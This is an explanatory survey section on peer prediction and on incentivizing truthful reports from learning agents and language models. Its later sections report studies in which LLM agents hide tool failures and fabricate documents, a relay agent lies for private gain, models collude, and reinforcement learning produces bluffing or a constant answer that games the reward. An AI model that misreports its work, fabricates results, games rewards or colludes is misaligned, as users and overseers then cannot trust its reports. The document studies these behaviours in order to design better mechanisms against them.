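Many applications involve a crowd rather than a fixed pair. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, model a large population in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. If a share $x_k$ of the population uses strategy $k$, which earns $U_k$ against an average of $A$, that share changes at the rate

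$$\dot x_k = x_k\,(U_k - A).$$

Biologists first used this equation, the *replicator dynamic*, to study evolution. Multiplicative weights becomes the same equation when agents learn in very small steps.

The payment rule can determine whether honesty spreads. Suppose a share $h$ of diners is honest and the rest always say "good". If the principal pays 1 for plain agreement, an honest diner earns $0.5+0.3h$ on average and the others earn $1-0.5h$, so honesty spreads only if more than 62.5% of diners start out honest. Under correlated agreement, an honest diner earns $0.3h$ on average and the others earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share.

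Shnayder and colleagues measured how often a population starting from a random mixture of strategies ends up honest. With two possible answers, plain agreement and the original peer-prediction method often led to everyone giving the same answer, even when at least half the population started honest. A design by Jurca and Faltings compares each agent with at least three peers and pays nothing when all of them give the same answer. This removes the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer, but it did little better because populations still settled very close to them. Correlated agreement led to honesty from every starting mixture.

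They then modeled each of the 104 questions using the online-course grades described earlier. Each question had two to five possible grades, and they tried 100 random starting mixtures per question. Correlated agreement was again the most reliable mechanism. Another mechanism that compares reports across tasks did well in theory but lost much of its advantage when each piece of work had only three other graders, which is typical of such courses.

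These results look better than Feng and colleagues' partly because Shnayder and colleagues left out flipping, which they consider unnatural. With a share $f$ of flippers, honesty in the restaurant example would earn $0.3(h-f)$, so a population with more flippers than honest diners would move toward flipping. Shnayder and colleagues also broke ties in favor of honesty over other strategies that use the signal, and ignored the random variation that affects small groups. Leaving out flipping seems reasonable for students grading essays, but less so for software that tries every option with equal probability.

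### When agents see more than they can report

A diner's experience of a meal is more detailed than "good" or "bad". In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), each agent sees a number and reports "high" if it exceeds some threshold. In the paper's main example, the number is the sum of a part shared by all agents and a part specific to each agent, both drawn from a standard normal distribution.

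Suppose the principal pays for plain agreement and announces a threshold of 0.1. An agent that sees 0.11 should report "high", but it thinks there is only a 48% chance that its peer is above the threshold, so it reports "low". If other borderline agents do the same, the threshold they actually use rises to perhaps 0.13. Agents just above 0.13 then have the same reason to report "low", and the process continues until every agent reports "low". Agents would keep to a threshold of exactly zero, but any small disturbance would start the same drift.

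Correlated agreement stops the drift toward constant reports, but it doesn't let the principal choose the threshold. An agent at the threshold $\tau$ compares the probability that its peer is below $\tau$, given what the agent saw, with the overall probability that an agent is below $\tau$. In the example, these are equal only when $\tau$ is zero. If the principal sets a higher threshold, agents near it earn more by reporting "high", and the threshold agents use falls back to zero. A teacher who wanted only the top tenth of essays to pass would end up passing half of them. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detailed reports, such as low, medium or high, and combining them into two categories afterward, which gives the principal a wider choice of stable thresholds.

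Each agent in this model makes small adjustments that slightly increase its reward. Over time, these adjustments change what the reports mean, even though no agent ever decides to lie.

### What people did when paid

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction over repeated rounds. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 1,988 workers played 861 games. In each round, the players in a group visited the same randomly chosen house on Halloween. Every house gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the candies at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players according to one another's claims.

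The groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk, but players saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to the average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The instructions stressed that players could claim either candy. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Groups that settled on uninformative answers | Groups that settled on honesty |
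|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | About 46% on "M&M's", a few on "gummy bears" | About 5% |
| Three players, matching on either candy pays the same | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Four players, no equilibrium where all give the same answer | Under 5% on a split of three against one | None |
| Four players, all giving the same answer pays very little | Under 2% | None |

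Under the first rule, an honest group would have earned $0.91 per player per round, while a group that always said "M&M's" earned $1.50. Only 8% of groups began by always saying "M&M's", so most of the groups that ended up doing so learned to. Under the second rule, a group earned the same amount whichever candy it always reported, and groups coordinated on the more common one. Some players said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

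The results under the last two rules reflect worse on peer prediction, because those rules removed the temptation but did not make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random guessing. Under the fourth, only 16% of players were honest throughout, even though honest groups would have earned $0.50 per round, compared with $0.15 for groups that all gave the same answer.

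In a fifth version, players received a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behavior. Telling the clown the truth took no effort, but tasting food carefully or reading an essay does, and flat pay gives people no reason to make that effort. Players on flat pay also worked alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the payment wasn't the only difference. Keeping groups fixed also made coordination easier than it would be on a platform that keeps changing an agent's peers.

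The experiment didn't test correlated agreement, under which constant answers earn nothing. Its first two results match the theory's predictions for payment rules that reward constant answers more than honest ones. The last two suggest that people may not find the honest equilibrium even when the obvious alternatives pay badly, at least when the payment table is complicated.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues describe one from 2014 where simple peer scoring encouraged effort and workers didn't appear to coordinate on uninformative answers, perhaps because there were many possible answers. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. A later trial on long-term forecasts was inconclusive. According to the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation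 without ground truth* (2024), every group of Mechanical Turk workers in the trial forecast worse than random guessing.

### Language models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. One model, the generator, answers questions. Several others, the discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct, and they learn from payments based on one another's judgments. The generator learns from the discriminators' majority verdict, and no model is given the correct answers.

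To pay two discriminators, the method splits a batch of questions in half. For each half, it counts how often both said "correct" ($n_{11}$), how often both said "incorrect" ($n_{00}$), and how often they disagreed in each direction ($n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$). It then computes the determinant

$$n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}$$

and pays each discriminator the product of the two halves' determinants. A discriminator that always gives the same verdict makes both determinants zero, so it earns nothing.

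With eight questions and the same probabilities as in the restaurant example, the average payment is

$$3.24\,(p_1+p_0-1)^2\,(q_1+q_0-1)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances that a discriminator reports honestly after judging an answer correct or incorrect, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for its peer. Two honest discriminators earn 3.24 each. But because of the squares, a discriminator that flips every verdict also earns 3.24 when its peer is honest, whereas under correlated agreement it would lose 0.3 per task.

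Under correlated agreement, an agent that flips its reports learns to report more honestly when its peer is honest. Under the determinant payment, the outcome depends on the agent's own starting point. An agent that starts out more honest than random earns more by becoming more honest, and one that starts out less honest than random earns more by flipping more consistently. This holds whether the peer is mostly honest or mostly flipping, as long as the peer's reports carry some information.

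Chen and colleagues prove that each discriminator's average regret goes to zero and that the discriminators' strategies converge to honesty. They assume that the strategies stay close to an honest one throughout, for instance because the models have already been trained to be truthful. They also assume that payments are concave near honesty, so that each step toward it gains less than the last, but the formula above is convex, so each step gains more. Learners that start near honesty should still move toward it, since the payment keeps rising, but the proof doesn't establish this. They also treat honesty as the only equilibrium. This can be true only near the honest strategy, because if all discriminators give constant verdicts, none has a reason to change.

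In the experiments, three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each went through ten rounds of updates on batches of eight questions. The updates changed the probabilities attached to the models' verdicts and left the models unchanged. The table compares the accuracy of the majority's answers with that of the best of four other methods.

| Test | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
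| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weaker discriminators improved most. On MMLU, one rose from 42% to 69%, above the 63% that the best discriminator had initially scored on its own. On GPQA, however, all the methods scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

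The accuracy gains provide little evidence about lying, because the models had no reason to misreport. The improvement could come largely from pooling three models' judgments. None of the four comparison methods isolates the effect of the payment rule by having the same discriminators learn from plain agreement instead. The theory also requires the discriminators' errors to be independent given the right answer, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

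### Lying to one's own agent

Software agents often act for somebody else. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding program what a click is worth, and the program learns how to bid. Even if the program always bids as well as it can with the information it has, the advertiser may gain by giving it a false value.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that learning agents may not settle on honest bids even in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a person never gains by misstating what the item is worth. In their example, two programs bid repeatedly using multiplicative weights, one for a user who values the item at 1 and the other for a user who values it at 0.5. The first program soon learns to bid above 0.5 and always wins. The second then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it gets no feedback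 that would teach it to bid its full 0.5. Its bids stay spread out between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

If the first user actually values the item at 0.4 and tells the program so, the program always loses to the other one, which bids as if the item is worth 0.5. If the user claims a value of 1, the program always wins at an average price of 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction. For first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, Kolumbus and Nisan find instead that a user does best by telling its program the truth, as long as the programs' bids settle down. A person bidding directly in such an auction would want to bid less than the item is worth.

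The problem also arises outside auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose programs decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their programs the true cost, each earns a profit of 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the other firm's program learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both firms misreport, each ends up claiming a cost of 2/5 and earning only 1/50. Each program responds well to the other, but only the user can anticipate how the other program will react to a lie.

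A principal that collects reports from learning agents also has to consider the agents' users. Even if a mechanism teaches an agent to report its information honestly, that information may be false because the user lied to the agent.

The problem in the second-price auction arises because the losing program gets the same payoff from every losing bid. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) show in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that many other auctions without randomness have the same problem when the losing program learns no faster than the winning one. They also prove that programs learn to bid their users' stated values if every other bid is strictly worse, which the auctioneer can ensure by adding a little randomness.

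For example, the auctioneer could occasionally pick one bidder at random and offer it the item at a random price between 0 and 1, selling if the bid is at least that high. A program that values the item at 0.5 but bids 0.3 would miss bargains at prices between 0.3 and 0.5, losing 0.02 on average each time it received such an offer. This loss is small, but large enough for the program to learn from. Once programs bid the values they have been given, the auction is again close to an ordinary second-price auction, and users have little to gain by lying to their programs.

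The randomness costs the auctioneer some revenue because the item sometimes goes to the lower bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues find that an auctioneer who must use the same rules in every round loses revenue of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with a standard auction among fully rational bidders. An auctioneer who randomizes at first and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction, at a time fixed in advance, loses only about $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, switching reduces the loss from about 32,000 to 1,000.

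## Whether agents share errors or collude

A principal can learn the truth by comparing reports only if the reports agree because they are true. Reports can also agree because honest agents make the same mistake, because agents scored on agreement each learn to give the same convenient answer, or because agents deliberately coordinate.

### When honest agents make the same mistake

Suppose two agents judge whether claims are true. Half the claims are true, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time, equally often about true claims and false ones. How often both are wrong depends on the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for agents with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

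$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the example, this comes to $0.01+0.09\rho$. Shared errors have the following effect on correlated agreement, which pays for matching on the same task and charges for matching on different ones:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Reports match | Average pay | Share of agreements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82% | 0.32 | 1.2% |
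| 0.2 | 2.8% | 86% | 0.36 | 3.3% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 92% | 0.42 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.50 | 10% |

The agents are equally accurate in every row, but they earn more when they share more errors. An agent that makes the common mistake has no reason to lie, since it still earns most by reporting what it believes. But the principal gets false answers that look well supported. Even an agent that was never wrong would match its peer only 90% of the time and earn 0.40, less than the 0.42 that agents earn when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

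An agent that can predict the common mistake gains by repeating it, like the better-informed diner in the earlier example. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but an expert knows that the answer is Maine.

### How many errors language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from the HELM leaderboard. Good models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging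 Face data, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In a third sample, 20 models rated how well résumés fit jobs, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

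The chance benchmark treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so questions with one attractive wrong answer may explain part of the agreement above chance. Shared errors affect a principal in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

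Recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8%, the correlated agreement mechanism would pay these judges about 0.44 each and a judge that was never wrong 0.42. These payments would be equal at an error correlation of 0.46. Because the study's 95% interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68, the penalty for being right is likely but not certain.

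A common way to express the loss is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The three judges above count as 1.4 independent judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another and counted as 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. If nine independent judges of the same accuracy had all agreed, they would have matched it about 99.99% of the time. Some items are harder for everybody, but this explained only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

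The results for numerical estimates are similar. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. Different models' average errors on each question had a raw correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate this figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64–0.67. All the models also tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but removing that trend still leaves a correlation of 0.60–0.69.

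Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. When agents debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared didn't change. Rewarding agents for agreement would have given them much higher scores after the debate for answers that were hardly more accurate.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose listed answer is B, though all four models tested answered D. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible cases of this, and removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5%.

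Language models may share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough.

Comparing agents that share errors may still show a principal which agents are better, even when it can't tell which of their shared answers are wrong. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents evaluated one another, and their peer scores correlated with true accuracy at 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.87 on another. Agents may have seen these benchmarks in training, which could inflate both figures.

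### Drifting to a convenient answer

Agents that learn from an agreement score can also stop using what they know. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on science questions and was rewarded when its answer matched most of its own attempts. By step 846, it answered 0 to every question and got the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In one case, its reasoning contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams, just before it answered 0.

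Such training doesn't always end this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones depends on whether the errors in the reward push learning in a common direction. Correlated agreement would also have removed the reward for answering 0 every time, because it gives no reward for constant answers.

It gives much less protection against a convenient answer that varies from task to task, like the shared coin in the discussion of spot checks. In Kong and Schoenebeck's version of the essay-grading example, half the essays are good, and a grader who reads carefully judges quality correctly 70% of the time. A grader who checks only the writing judges that correctly 90% of the time, and length is obvious to everyone. If both graders report the same feature, correlated agreement pays them as follows:

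| What both graders report | Reports match | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 |
| Grammar and writing | 82% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 |

Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium here. Good essays are usually well written, so the quality of the writing predicts a careful peer's verdict better than a grader's own reading does. If the peer honestly reports the essay's quality, a grader earns 0.08 by doing the same and 0.096 by reporting how well the essay is written. Graders can therefore start to drift toward reporting the writing even if each expects the others to stay honest.

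Kong and Schoenebeck propose, on theoretical grounds, paying only for agreement that the easy feature doesn't explain. For example, the principal could compare essays only with others that are equally well written. Two graders who report only how well an essay is written would then earn nothing, while two who report its quality would earn about 0.05. The proposal assumes that careful graders can predict what careless ones will say, and that the principal either knows which features are easy or has enough tasks to find out.

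### Deliberate coordination

Agents that coordinate can immediately pick the answer that pays best, without having to learn it. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) consider customers who are paid for matching one another's reviews of a plumber. Honest customers earn \$1.40 on average, but if they all agree to report bad work, each gets \$2.62, even though three-quarters of the jobs went well.

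As in the design described earlier, the repair is to compare each review with several others and pay less when all of them match. How well such repairs work depends on how many agents collude, whether they can assign members different roles, and whether they can pay one another. No payment rule works if one party controls every account and can move money between them.

Colluders may also care about something other than the score. If hospitals all overstated a drug's effect by the same amount, as in the discussion of fines, they would pay no more in fines than if they had reported honestly, and they would still mislead the principal.

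In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents collude in shared tasks such as scheduling hospital patients or dividing up software work. They compared teams in which two agents could coordinate privately with teams in which none could. They mainly measured how much closer the pair came to their best possible rewards than their teammates came to theirs.

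Without any instruction to collude, the pair gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models tested. When instructed to maximize its joint reward, the pair gained with 15. If the opportunity to coordinate made no difference, chance would produce 11 or more gains about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The average gain without instructions was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true gain could easily be zero. The agents' conversations did change, and a language model that rated them for collusion scored them 0.51 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5.

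The study is therefore good evidence that many models will pursue a coalition's interests when told to, but weak evidence that they do so unprompted. It doesn't show how they would respond to an agreement score, because the coalitions gained from their choices in the task, not from matching reports. Also, most teams consisted of copies of a single model.

### Choosing different peers

The most thoroughly tested response is to compare agents with peers unlike themselves. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to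 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint mistakes. The rest would occur even if errors were independent, and reducing them takes more accurate models.

Choosing models of different ability reduces error correlation more than choosing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was 0.07.

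A leading model would earn about 0.15 under correlated agreement, instead of 0.44, if its peer were a small open model, so the principal would have to pay roughly three times as much for the same incentive. A judge that was never wrong would earn 0.16, so it would no longer lose money by being right. Mixed groups aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that no mixture of models significantly beat their most accurate model.

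Agents trained on different data might share fewer errors, but none of these studies tested this by training otherwise identical models on separate data. Comparing models from different companies or model families is an imperfect substitute, since their training data may overlap heavily.

In theory, random pairing deters small coalitions. In the restaurant example, honest diners earn 0.3 when paired with each other, colluders who follow a shared cue earn 0.5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If a share $c$ of diners collude, colluders average $0.5c$ and honest diners $0.3(1-c)$, so colluders earn more only if they make up more than 37.5% of the pool. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves a related result for agents that report trained classifiers. Under correlated agreement, honesty remains the best strategy with up to half the agents reporting adversarially, as long as the honest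 agents' classifiers are believed to be as accurate as possible. If they are only half as informative, the limit falls to a third. Random pairing doesn't help with a mistake or habit that the whole pool shares.

### Disagreement as a warning

The principal can also check the reports when agents disagree and give little weight to their agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends this after a second model's disagreement exposed a faulty software translation that had already passed its tests. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested the idea on three benchmarks and found that a second model's response to an answer predicted errors better than the first model's uncertainty did.

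In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. They also suggest asking about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two agents both accept both claims, the principal can tell that they share an error without knowing any arithmetic. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this test could prove only 2% to 11%. It misses agents that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

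### Measuring a particular group

To find out whether comparison works for a given group of agents, the principal needs tasks whose truth it knows. It can then compare how much of the agents' agreement comes from correct answers and how much from shared errors. For two agents with error rate $p$ and two equally common answers, average pay under correlated agreement splits into

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(1-2p)^2}_{\text{from tracking the truth}}+\underbrace{2\rho\,p(1-p)}_{\text{from shared errors}}.$$

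With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.56, the two parts are 0.32 and 0.10. An agent that is always right earns $\tfrac12(1-2p)$, so the score favors it over agents that share errors only if

$$\rho<\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}.$$

The limit is 0.44 when agents are wrong 10% of the time and 0.29 when they are wrong 30% of the time.

A principal that relies on larger groups must also measure how often all the agents are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. For example, if three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and no two agents' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. Fully independent errors would give a rate of 0.1%. Chen found that all 67 models studied failed together on 5.2% of a set of math problems, whereas the pairwise correlations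 predicted about 2%.

Accurate agents make few errors, so these measurements need many tasks. Chen's 5.2% is 17 out of 330 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The tasks must also resemble the real ones, since the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the model pairs and datasets that Gorbett and colleagues tested.

A test run before the agents start learning from the score can reveal only the mistakes they already share. To detect drift, the principal has to repeat the test as the agents learn. To detect collusion, the principal has to mix test tasks with real ones so that the agents can't tell them apart, because colluders who recognized a test could answer it honestly.

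## What experiments with language models show

The mechanisms described so far assume that an agent misreports when it gains by doing so and reports truthfully otherwise. Language models may not behave this way. Their false reports could be mistakes, or habits from training that have little to do with the reward, in which case changing the reward might not reduce them much.

### Claiming success after a tool has failed

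In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language-model agents 200 tasks they couldn't complete as asked. The user saw only the agent's final message, and another model judged whether that message disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | What the agent concealed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file would not open | That it had not read the file | 62.5% |
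| The file lacked the needed information | That the answer came from elsewhere | 76% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one did | That it had used the other file | 54% |
| The agent had no tool to download a document | That the download had failed | 72% |
| The document did not exist | That it had found nothing | 61% |

In the last two cases, agents also created a fake copy of the document in 22% and 45% of tasks. The judge counted an agent as honest if its message or the file contained any hint that the content was invented. Agents varied widely in how often they concealed a problem. When a file would not open, GPT-4.1 concealed this 27.5% of the time and Kimi-K2 97.5% of the time.

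Some of these false reports could be errors, especially where an agent had to notice that a file was irrelevant. Others are hard to explain as errors. In one published log, an agent's search returned "Dose found: None", but the agent reported a specific dose. Other agents wrote a fake medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as if they had downloaded it. These logs were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often agents had noticed the failure.

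It is less clear that the falsehoods served a goal, since nobody offered the agents anything for lying. Some tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which made it hard to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the agents, concealment fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%.

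Guo and colleagues suggest that training favors answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the agents were repeating a habit that training had rewarded, and a principal would have to overcome that habit as well as any current incentive to lie.

### Misreporting for a private gain

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a clear reason to lie. Two agents explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends four cells and their true values to the first agent, the relay, which passes them on to the second agent. The second agent knows only what the relay tells it. It picks a cell, and the relay then picks from the rest. Each agent aims first to maximize the team's total and second its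 own score.

Over eight runs of four rounds, 72 of the relay's 128 reported values were false, or 56.2%. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 75% between runs. The first round of one run went as follows:

| True value of the cell | Value the relay reported | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | The relay |
| 1 | 2 | The second agent |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| −1 | −1 | Nobody |

With honest reports, the second agent would presumably have taken the cell worth 2 and left the relay the one worth 1. The lie moved one point from the second agent to the relay, and the team gets 3 points either way. A relay that follows its two objectives in order would therefore tell this lie.

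Most of these false reports were probably not mistakes, since the relay only had to copy four small numbers. The most common ones changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, as a relay would do to steer its partner away from the best cell. But later in the same run, the relay gained nothing by reporting a −1 as a 1 when it was already offering its partner a cell marked 2, and this could have lowered the team's score.

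Huang and colleagues do not compare these runs with any in which the relay had no score of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the misreporting was caused by the relay having its own score. The coordinator also knew every true value and could have checked the relay's reports, but the rules did not penalize lying.

### Describing a reward in the prompt

*DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), compares models' behavior on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a sentence or event meant to encourage deception. The addition may be a threatened penalty, a promised benefit, a statement that nobody will check, or a goal that conflicts with honesty. Another model judged whether the nine models tested had misrepresented the information they had. On a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts agreed with those of human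 reviewers 97% of the time.

| Type of task | Deceptive, neutral version | Deceptive, with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

A model that couldn't do a task should fail at about the same rate in both versions, so the average increase of 42 percentage points is good evidence that much of the misreporting depended on the situation and not on ability. Low rates in the neutral version also didn't reliably predict low rates under encouragement. On long projects, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 1.5% to 48%. In the tool-use tasks, promised benefits produced the highest rate of deception in eight of the nine models.

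However, the added wording sometimes changed more than the stakes. In one task, the agent tries to download an inspection record and gets an error. The neutral version is a request for the status of the evidence. The other version adds, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." No such location exists, so the agent can comply only by making one up. Some of the increase may therefore reflect obedience to a misleading instruction. An experiment could separate this from the effect of the stakes by promising the same benefit for a report of success in one version and for an accurate report in the other.

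Adding inducements to deceive sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues increased the inducements in Claude Opus 5's tasks from one to all four, deception fell from 59% to 19% and refusals rose from 24% to 57%. In the economic theory, a larger reward for lying would not make an agent more honest. Many of the model's responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that it recognized the heavier pressure as an attempt to make it deceive.

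### Rewards that change the model

Those prompts only described rewards, and no model received anything or learned from the result. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which rewards change the model.

In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives $b$ without any check. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives $r$ if a checker confirms the failure. When the program is buggy, the model can collect $b$ for certain by bluffing, or try for $r$ and succeed with probability $p$. Honesty pays better on average if

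$$pr > b.$$

One of the code models started with a success rate $p$ of 73.5%, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$ for $pr/b$ to reach 1. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, every run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model honest more than 20% of the time. Runs that started below that threshold usually collapsed into bluffing unless practice raised $p$ quickly enough.

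On one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. The classifier could still recover the right answer from the activations after honesty collapsed, so the bluffing was not simply a loss of ability. Large rewards for the honest verdict also made both code models call correct programs buggy, about half of them when $pr/b$ was 3.

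So training rewards can determine whether a model misreports, at least in small models. But these rewards worked because a checker could confirm the honest answer. The result supports the reasoning behind spot checks, but it doesn't show whether a model would respond the same way to rewards based on other models' reports.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained and evaluated language models with peer prediction. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, helps to score them. For each pair of participants, one is the *source*, whose answer the method is scoring, and the other is the *target*. The source receives

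$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the expert assigns. An answer scores well if it makes the target's answer easier to predict. Every participant takes each role in turn, so none can treat its answers as a source differently from its answers as a target.

The expert doesn't need the right answer. It receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer, and computes its probability of writing the target's exact text. It then repeats the calculation without the source's answers.

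In the restaurant example where two diners have the same experience 80% of the time and good and bad meals are equally common, the average scores are as follows, if the target is honest and the expert expects honesty:

| What the source does | Average score, in bits |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.28 |
| Always says "good" | −0.32 |
| Reports the opposite | −0.92 |

The honest score equals the mutual information payment described earlier. As with that payment, a source that always reports the opposite of what it observed earns as much as an honest one once the expert has learned to reverse its reports.

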